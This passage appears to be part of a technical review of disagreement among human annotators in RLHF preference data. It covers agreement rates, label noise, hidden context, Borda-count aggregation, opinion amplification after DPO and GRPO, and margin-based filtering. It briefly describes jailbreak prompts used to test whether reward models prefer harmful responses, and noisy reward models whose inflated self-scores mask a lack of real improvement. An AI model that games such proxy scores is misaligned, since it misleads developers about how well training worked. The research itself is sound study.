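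The proposed test adds little to the cost of labeling. If a company buys 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. The team recommends 15–20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who labels at random. It is not enough to rank careful annotators against one another, because even with 20 repeats, the estimate for a person whose true consistency is 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

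### Published agreement rates

Published rates are hard to compare because researchers define agreement differently. Some report how often two people pick the same answer, which would be 50% by chance with two options. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises large differences more than small ones, so two people lower it more when they strongly prefer opposite answers than when they slightly prefer opposite answers. *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, uses leave-one-out agreement, which compares each annotator with the others.

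The table also includes *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which applied RLHF to summaries before InstructGPT, and *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark whose annotators were students.

| Data | Date | Who is compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 2020 | Two annotators | Same choice | 72% |
| | | Annotator and researcher | Same choice | 77% |
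| | | Two researchers | Same choice | 73% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Annotators who supplied training data | Same choice | 72.6% |
| | | Annotators who supplied none | Same choice | 77.3% |
| MultiPref | 2024 | Four annotators per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 2024 | Annotators | Agreement rate | 70% |
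| *RMB*, harmlessness | 2024 | Annotators | Agreement rate | 86% |
| *HREF* | 2024 | Four annotators per pair | Leave-one-out | 67.0% |
| *HREF*, AI judge | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo and annotators | Leave-one-out | 64.8–67.4% |

Stiennon and colleagues disagreed with one another about as often as their annotators did, so the annotators' disagreement isn't simply due to a lack of expertise. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can correct slips and misreadings more easily than differences in values, which suggests that slips and misreadings caused much of the disagreement, though some researchers may have given way to a colleague.

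Conflicting labels don't seem to come mainly from poor annotators. Stiennon and colleagues excluded the annotators who agreed least with others, but this didn't improve the reward model. In the InstructGPT project, the annotators who supplied training data had passed a screening test, yet they agreed with one another less than the unscreened annotators did.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of annotators they weren't trained on. They split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on the training groups. The small gap suggests that the annotators shared most of the preferences a reward model could learn. The test didn't measure whether other people would agree with them, since all the annotators came from the same few vendors.

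By *HREF*'s measure, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The range in the table reflects different ways of using the model as a judge. Giving it a human-written answer for comparison raised its agreement from 64.8% to 66.4%. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so current judges may do better.

High agreement can also result from how the pairs were selected. For one comparison, *RMB* used only pairs on which all three annotators had made the same choice. AI judges matched the human choice on 76–98% of these pairs, depending on the method and the task.

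### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined each annotator's labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts came mostly from real users. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

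The larger percentages are shares of pairs rather than of labels, and one dissenting label can make a pair count as diverging. If four people label each pair and each accidentally picks the worse answer 10% of the time, about 34% of pairs will have at least one dissenting label, even though 90% of the labels are right. The share of diverging pairs therefore also depends on how many people label each pair.

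Three of the authors read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted every reason they could see for the disagreement.

| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one or act as one | 20% | 22% |
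| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Level of detail or expertise | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A mistake that an annotator could miss | 14% | 24% |
| How to refuse | Two replies that reject the premise of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
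| Claimed inability | Saying that a garbled sum can't be solved, or trying to solve it | 4% | 4% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many pairs had several causes of disagreement. The larger percentages have a standard error of about 7 points, so the exact order is uncertain. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which helps explain why disagreements about safety are more common there.

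Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Reward models tend to learn the average preference, which is for longer answers, even though some people prefer short ones. Errors accounted for a minority of the disagreements. According to the study, most came from individual preferences, and factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements.

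This evidence is weaker than the conclusion because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking annotators for their reasons or having them label the pairs again. When two answers differ in length and annotators disagree, some may always prefer short answers. Others may have noticed the length only that day, or thought both answers were fine and guessed. Ghafouri and colleagues would count only the first group as having a genuine preference. A cross-item test could separate these groups by checking whether people who chose the short answer in one pair also tend to choose short answers in others.

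When a request is ambiguous, as in the PostgreSQL prompt, two annotators who disagree may have identical tastes and differ only in what they think the user wanted. Teaching the model to ask the user would help more than teaching it which annotator prefers which answer.

AI judges can hide these conflicts by picking a winner even when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge a standard prompt that allowed ties. In MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57.3% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 64.6% of the others. When people disagreed about whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

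## What conflicting labels do to reward models and trained models

Ordinary training hides disagreement, much as an AI judge does. It pools all annotators' labels and weights them equally, whether an annotator misclicked, guessed or held a firm minority view. Random errors weaken the preferences a reward model learns but tend not to change how it ranks the answers. Systematic errors can reverse the ranking, and honest disagreement can make the model rank highest an answer that does more harm than good.

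### Random errors shrink differences

Suppose that 88% of careful judgements favour answer A over answer B, which corresponds to a score difference of 2 in the Bradley–Terry model. Now suppose that labelling mistakes reverse 30% of the labels at random. The labels that favour A then consist of unchanged judgements for A (0.88 × 0.7) and reversed judgements for B (0.12 × 0.3), which together make up 65% of all labels. The reward model therefore fits a difference of about 0.63 instead of 2.

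In general, if $p$ is the true preference and $e$ is the error rate, the preference in the data is

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors thus multiply the distance from an even split by $1-2e$. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, this factor is positive and the better answer still gets most of the labels.

Label errors weaken the preference signal, so detecting it takes more data. When two responses are nearly tied, errors leave the variance of the labels about the same, so the number of pairs needed for the same certainty grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the label error rate.

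| Error rate | How an 88% preference appears | Fitted score difference | Pairs needed near a tie | Highest possible accuracy on such labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 | 1× | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 | 1.6× | 90% |
| 20% | 73% | 0.99 | 2.8× | 80% |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 | 6.3× | 70% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.31 | 25× | 60% |
| 45% | 54% | 0.15 | 100× | 55% |

The last column applies when developers test the reward model on labels with the same errors. Even a model that always picks the better answer will disagree with every wrong label. Annotators typically agree on 73% of pairs. If the disagreements come from random errors, a perfect model would score 84%. If they come from pairs on which opinion is evenly split, no model could score above 73%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models scored 72.4%, so they had much room to improve only if the disagreements came from random errors.

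Label errors shrink large reward differences more than small ones. If 30% of labels are wrong, even a unanimous preference appears as 70%, so the learned rewards of two answers compared only with each other can't differ by more than 0.85. A true difference of 4 becomes 0.81, hardly more than the 0.63 for a true difference of 2. A developer could lower beta to compensate, but a beta that restores the small differences would leave the large ones too small.

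It is also hard to tell whether a single label has been reversed. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) assume that reversed and faithful labels are equally likely. They calculate that even the best possible rule for telling them apart, given the true scores, would be wrong 12% of the time when the scores differ by 2 and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

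### Errors that share a direction

Suppose the error rate is again 20% on average, but annotators make no mistakes on three-quarters of the pairs and pick the wrong answer 80% of the time on the rest. The difficult quarter might consist of pairs in which the wrong answer cites a convincing but invented source. On those pairs, the factor $1-2e$ is −0.6, so a true preference of 88% for the correct answer appears as 27%. More data from the same annotators would only reinforce the reward model's higher scores for answers with invented sources. An auditor who saw only the average error rate couldn't distinguish this dataset from one with harmless random errors.

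*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why ordinary training doesn't protect a reward model from wrong labels. The expected loss on an example is an average of the loss against the right label and the loss against wrong ones, weighted by that example's error rate. If wrong labels are more common than right ones, training fits the model to the wrong ones.

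Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels are wrong in public datasets, using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels a trained model rates as unlikely. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of Stanford Human Preferences. These figures are hard to accept as error rates. The models were trained to judge single responses, but a preference label only records that a response was better or worse than another. A good response that lost to an excellent one can therefore look mislabelled. Cleanlab can also miss systematic errors, because a model can learn to predict them.

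### What happens when researchers add noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how label noise affects trained policies. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, so they knew the right label for every pair. They corrupted a chosen share of the labels and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts or hold helpful conversations. They measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than one from the model before DPO.

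Below 30% noise, each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half its comparisons at 45% noise but fell below half at 50%, where the labels carry no information. This acceleration is consistent with the table above, where raising the error rate from 10% to 20% less than doubles the data needed, while raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples it.

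Shen and colleagues' results for reward models were more reassuring. They randomly reversed labels in four public datasets and reported that performance was largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy.

Those percentages make the damage look smaller than it was, because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would match 71% of that. Llama-2-7B had the worst result, keeping 78.9% of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy were 70%, it would have fallen to 55% and lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. On UltraFeedback, the same model kept 93.3%, so from the same peak it would have lost less than a quarter of that advantage.

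The two studies also measured different things. Shen and colleagues tested whether the reward model still ranked two given answers correctly. As noise increased, its predicted preferences moved towards 50% rather than reversing, and that shift alone doesn't change which answer ranks higher. It even improved calibration on UltraFeedback, where the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates fell from 0.183 to 0.086 at 30% noise, presumably because the original model was overconfident. Gao and colleagues measured what a policy learned, which also depends on how strongly the labels push it during a limited training run.

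Differences in the starting labels don't explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues began with labels that were correct by definition, while the public datasets already contained errors. If 20% of the original labels are wrong and researchers reverse a random 30%, the total error rate is 38%. The reward models therefore probably tolerated more noise than the nominal 30%, which sharpens the contrast with the policies.

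More recent tests support a middle position. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all of them random. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so making half the labels random is equivalent to reversing roughly 25% of them. At that level, the model kept three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

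In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured accuracy, score differences and the quality of selected answers in the same experiment. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score difference for the smaller model, while the larger model required 33%. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

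Label errors can halve the margin without changing which answer scores higher, so a halved margin is not by itself evidence of harm. By the formula above, a score difference of 2 halves at an error rate of 20%, and a very small difference halves at 25%. Wu's selection test is better evidence of the consequences. For each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models picked the best of up to 64 answers, and the model trained on the original labels graded their choices. The benefit of picking shrank as noise increased and disappeared at 50%. Yet each corrupted model gave its own choices higher scores as it had more answers to pick from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

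The grading model was also trained on HH-RLHF's imperfect labels, so the test measures how closely the other models' choices matched its own, not how much people liked them. The correlation between score and length, which doesn't depend on that grader, rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed, so the scores depended more on a superficial feature as the labels lost their information.

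The harm also depends on which labels are wrong, but the evidence conflicts on how. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward models lost nearly all their signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because reversing a 98% preference changes it to 2%, a much larger change than from 55% to 45%. Two of the three types of noise that Gao and colleagues tested also fall mainly on close pairs, but they did about as much harm as uniform noise at the same rate. Wu's reversals were more consistent, since every close pair had the wrong label, but that doesn't explain why consistent errors on clear pairs did less damage.

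### When the majority gains little and the minority loses a lot

Noise experiments assume that each pair has one right label. Suppose instead that, compared with the alternative, an answer benefits 60% of users by 1 unit and harms the other 40% by 5 units. Its average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 units. If everyone labels honestly, 60% of the labels still favour the answer, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher than the alternative.

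If the minority lost only 0.1 units each, the average effect would be +0.56. The labels and scores would be the same, because a choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not how much that person gains or loses. Training at a low beta magnifies small score differences, so in both cases a policy that started out equally likely to give either answer would, with a beta of 0.1, give the first one 98% of the time.

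*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imagined chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their labels train the chatbot to mention it less. This saves most users a little time, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

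Income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning information that influences the labels but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that when labels depend on hidden context, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit. Fitting people's actual gains and losses by least squares would recover the average, but a choice between two answers doesn't show how much a person gains or loses from each.

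Pooling does rank answers by average benefit if the differences between people, or between one person's moods, are spread around the average in the same way for every answer. Random misjudgements may come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example does not meet it, because the answer that mentions the grant matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

### How pooled labels rank several answers

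Pooling labels for more than two answers is like counting votes in an election. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which in preference data is the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to another one drawn at random. The term comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

The reason lies in the conditions for the best fit. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, this means that for each answer $a$,

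$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores $\hat r$ predict for $a$ when it is compared once with every other answer. The right side is the expected number of wins in the data. Since the predicted number rises with an answer's score, answers with more expected wins must have higher scores.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

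| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer A to each of the other two answers, but B has the highest Borda count. The fitted model scores B about 0.3 above A and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B. If developers removed C from the data, the model would score A above B.

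According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a known failure of the Borda count is that it can pass over an answer that wins every head-to-head vote. Choosing B here is still easy to defend, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. C's influence is harder to defend, because nobody ranks C first, yet its presence determines whether A or B wins. In real datasets, the competing answers are the ones the developers' models produced, so the choice of models can affect the ranking even if the annotators and their preferences stay the same.

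Annotators could also exploit the rule. If everyone in the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda count of B would fall to 40% and their favourite, A, would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a score that training can adjust separately for each answer, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. None of these assumptions holds for language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that voting rules assume a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast number of outputs and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda count therefore only approximates how training combines preferences.

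Random labelling slips are relatively harmless partly because they pull every win rate towards 50% by the same factor, so they can't change the order of the Borda counts.

Hidden context also includes the instructions that annotators received. HH-RLHF combines pairs labelled for helpfulness with pairs labelled for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set separately and on both together. They then used each reward model to score a safe response and a harmful one to each of a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful response.

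| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response nearly seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. This could happen even if neither set of annotators made mistakes, because they answered different questions and the reward model had no information about which question applied.

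### What mixed opinions do to the trained model

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a split of opinion in the training data affects a model's answers. They used multiple-choice questions from surveys of the US public and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

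The training data came from half the questions, with 25 reworded versions of each. For each comparison, the team built 11 datasets, raising the share of examples that favoured the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order. Every stage except the last used evenly balanced data.

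The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, counting only answers that match one of the two groups. Amplification is how much further the score lies from 50% than the mixture in the data does. If 70% of the examples favour Democrats and 85% of the model's matching answers do, amplification is 15 points. The table averages the published results over the three models and the three comparisons, for mixtures from 10% to 40% and from 60% to 90%.

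| Training | Amplification on trained questions | Lowest and highest of nine results | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 points | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 points |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 points | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 points |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 points | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 points |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 points | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 points |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 points | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 points |

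The highest possible average is 25 points, so SFT followed by DPO moved the models about two-thirds of the way to completely one-sided answers. The models amplified the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations. On questions outside the training data, their answers still moved towards the majority but were usually closer to an even split than the data.

At least some of this amplification comes from the main test rather than from training, because the test records only a model's most probable answer. On this test, a model that learned a 70–30 split perfectly would give the majority's answer every time and appear to amplify it by 30 points. If the team assigned the reworded examples to the groups at random, a model that learned the exact proportions for each question would show about 21 points on the table's measure, more than SFT did.

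Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and found that amplification was smaller, especially after SFT, but still positive. This result is inconclusive because the second measure compares the model's distance from each group with the distance between the groups. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose the first of two options. A model that gives this option a probability of 70%, matching the share in its training data, gets the most extreme score possible. Either way, users who always receive the most probable answer will see one-sided answers.

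DPO can also exaggerate a model's probabilities. With balanced data, the models' average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT and about 0.7 after DPO, on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). Among 25 versions of a question, chance can easily produce a split of 14 to 11, which DPO can turn into strong confidence at the beta of 0.1 used here.

GRPO may amplify less because it learns from differences between a model's own answers. The team sampled eight answers to each prompt and rewarded those that matched an opinion drawn at random from the mixture. When all eight answers choose the same option, their rewards barely differ and the model learns little. That would fit the low figure when GRPO followed DPO, which had already made the models confident.

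### Reasoning first, and undoing a preference

Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. Their agreement scores then followed the mixture closely, and were less one-sided than the data for the two sequences that end in DPO. The models still learned a preference, since a larger share of one group's opinions produced more answers that matched that group.

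These models were also trained differently from the others. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of reasoning in support of each answer. The result therefore doesn't show that a model trained on bare answers would become more balanced if a user asked it to think first. One possible explanation is that the reasoning commits the model to a side before it reaches the options. Arguments for the majority's answer can begin in many ways, so the most probable opening doesn't always lead to that answer.

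To test whether further training could remove a preference, the team first trained 11 versions of Llama, whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT brought each version to an even balance, using a mixture in which each group's share of the data was between 40% and 60%. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and those with an extreme preference needed data with a clear majority from the opposing group to reach an even balance.

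The formula for the DPO optimum predicts this, because balanced data leave the reference model unchanged, and here the reference model already had the preference. If the reference model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and beta is 0.1, 61% of the labels must oppose that answer to bring the optimum back to even. At 999 to 1, the figure is 67%. A run that stops before reaching the optimum would need a higher share of opposing labels.

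Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences harder to remove. With DPO first, four of 11 starting points for Llama, five for Qwen and eight for OLMo never reached an even balance, whatever the final mixture. With GRPO first, the numbers were three, seven and none. SFT's advantage may partly come from its learning rate, which was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO.

A balanced score can also hide differences in how models were trained to reach it. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the question and pick the opposing group's answer. Among Llama models that had one training stage after SFT and ended up favouring Democrats, the instruction changed 39% of the answers matching that preference if the model had been neutral after SFT, but 14% if it had already favoured Democrats.

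The team also asked trained Llama models questions on common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, then fine-tuned smaller models from three families on the answers. The smaller models acquired the Llama models' preferences on the survey questions, even though their own training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

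## Whether clearer contrast reduces disagreement

In the Bradley–Terry model, weak contrast and disagreement are almost the same thing, because a single score difference describes each pair of answers and determines how often two labels match. If annotators prefer one answer with probability $p$, two independent labels agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is 96% for a score difference of 4, 79% for 2 and barely over 50% for 0.2. Taken literally, the model implies that every disputed label comes from answers that are too close, and that more distinct answers would fix both problems.

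### Close calls are harder to repeat

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from October, tested whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to nine entries from the participant's memory profile and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

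| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences were more repeatable, as expected if clearer contrast reduces disagreement, but the sample is small. The difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, even before accounting for the judgements coming from only ten people. A study would need about 150 repeated judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

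Participants failed to repeat about a third of their choices, even though the researchers had selected the pairs for contrast. For each participant, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences due to memory. It's easy to tell an answer that mentions your job from one that doesn't, but you may not care which one you get. A rating of "much better" measures how strongly a person prefers an answer, which is closer to a margin than to contrast. Participants judged answers about their own lives, so these figures measure each person's consistency rather than agreement between people.

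An older and much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, breaks down the accuracy of its reward models by how much better the annotator rated the chosen response. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on its own kind of data.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
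| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Meta's researchers report that annotators agreed with one another more when the responses were distinct. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared arguments agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, but they were more consistent on pairs that an AI judge had scored far apart.

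The Llama 2 report treats "significantly better" and "more distinct" as the same thing, which is the assumption in question. How clear a pair is also depends on the criterion used to compare the responses. When annotators rated one response significantly better for helpfulness, the safety reward model scored that response higher only 64.6% of the time.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that pairs with large differences in reward score can also have doubtful labels. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, then subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score for each held-out pair and averaged the result across the models. When GPT-4 relabeled the pairs, it agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages and 54.4% of those near zero, but only 16.4% of the 500 with the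 lowest averages, where the reward models scored the rejected response higher.

The low agreement near zero fits the idea that close answers cause conflicting labels. The pairs with the most negative differences do not fit it, because the reward models score the rejected response clearly higher than the chosen one. In one example, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", while the rejected one gives a paragraph of sensible advice. The average difference for this pair is −5.86, so greater contrast would hardly have helped.

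### Keeping only pairs with a large margin

If close pairs cause unreliable labels, removing them should improve training. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested this with a metric they call preference difference:

$$\text{PD} = |r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)|$$

The scores come from an initial reward model trained on the full dataset. Their argument starts from the fact that most datasets have only one label per pair. If 70% of annotators would prefer the first answer, the ideal loss gives a weight of 0.7 to that ordering and 0.3 to the other, but a single label gives all the weight to one ordering. Lin and colleagues derive the mean squared error that this causes in the loss:

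$$\text{MSE} = \big[\text{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\Delta^2\big]$$

Here $p$ is the true probability of preferring the chosen response, and $r_\Delta$ is the score difference. The bracketed term shrinks when preferences are strong on average and vary little from pair to pair. "Consistent" in the paper's title refers to this low variation between pairs, not to agreement among annotators.

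The formula multiplies two separate averages, which is valid only if $p$ and $r_\Delta^2$ are unrelated, but Lin and colleagues calculate $p$ from $r_\Delta$. Without separate averaging, the squared error on one pair is $(1-p)^2 r_\Delta^2$. This is 0 for an exact tie, 0.008 for a difference of 0.2, 0.057 for 2 and 0.005 for 4, so close pairs are among the least harmful by this measure. A better reason for dropping them is that their labels are close to random.

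The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. For the fifth of pairs with the largest preference difference, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, and its verdicts matched 83% of the original labels. For the lowest fifth, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40% and matched fewer than half the labels.

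They then trained models on the pairs with the largest differences, keeping between 40% and 90% of the data. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response. For each kind of subset, it shows the best result among the sizes they tried.

| Model and method | All pairs | Random subset | High-difference subset |
|---|---|---|---|
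| OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% (60%) |

Filtering beat training on all pairs by 5 to 11 points. Lin and colleagues put the best trade-off at 50–60% of the data and think that stricter filtering teaches the reward model an oversimplified preference. (A later section discusses which margins are best for training.)

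It is less clear that the gains came from removing close pairs. The formula uses the absolute difference between the scores, but the results suggest that the pairs were sorted by the signed difference. Near-ties should match GPT-4's labels about half the time, but the lowest fifth of pairs matched them less often, and reward models trained on the lowest-ranked pairs were less than 50% accurate. The filter may therefore have removed many pairs whose labels contradicted the reward model's scores, as in the example about studying for a test.

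Filtering also kept the labels that tended to match GPT-4's, and GPT-4 then graded the trained models. On held-out human labels, the reward models trained on the filtered data were about as accurate as the others. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they assigned to the chosen response, was higher, but this shows greater confidence rather than better predictions.

### Clear contrast can divide people

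Annotators can disagree even when two answers are clearly different. Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal. One answer says the decision belongs to the woman, and the other says the state should ban abortion to protect the fetus. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer the first answer and 40% the second, two annotators chosen at random agree only 52% of the time.

If the two responses were instead equally good neutral summaries of the debate, annotators who could declare a tie would mostly do so, and would therefore agree. The original pair, which has clearer contrast, produces more disagreement, but its labels are more informative because each one reflects a view that the annotator would probably express again a week later.

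Weak contrast can hide a division of opinion. Movva and colleagues found that answers to abortion prompts in PRISM differ mainly in whether they engage with the question at all. Answers that give substantive information have a win rate 11 points higher. People with opposite views on abortion can both prefer the informative answer, so matching labels don't mean that they agree about abortion.

Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, give a less political example. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One answer offers comfort through faith, and another says healing takes time. If a model never produces the first kind of answer, its developers won't learn which users would have preferred it.

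A reward model's margin, the difference between its scores for two answers, doesn't reliably show whether annotators agreed. In a study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined ratings from HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5. The margin averaged 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them saw a tie, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A filter that removes pairs with small margins would tend to remove the ties but keep many of the most divisive pairs.

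### Why dataset averages cannot separate the two faults

In the earlier example dataset, 55% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones support some policy, and the rest oppose it. The value gap of 0.1 looks like weak contrast. If responses are drawn independently, the two in a pair take opposite sides in 50.5% of pairs. The supporting response is chosen in about 60% of those (30.25% of all pairs, compared with 20.25% where the opposing response is chosen).

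A public that is firmly split 60 to 40 would produce the same figures if it labelled a dataset in which half the pairs set the two sides against each other. So would several other situations:

| What lies behind the averages | Pairs with opposite stances | Supporting answer wins | Two people agree | One person repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pairs differ, and everyone prefers support | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
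| Half differ, and people are firmly split | 50.5% | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| Half differ, and everyone prefers support but makes errors on 40% of labels | 50.5% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Half differ, and everyone agrees, but the preferred side depends on the question | 50.5% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The last three columns refer only to pairs with opposite stances. All four datasets have the same averages, but only the first has weak contrast, and reading the pairs is enough to identify it. Labels from a second person identify the fourth dataset, and repeated labels from the same person distinguish the second from the third.

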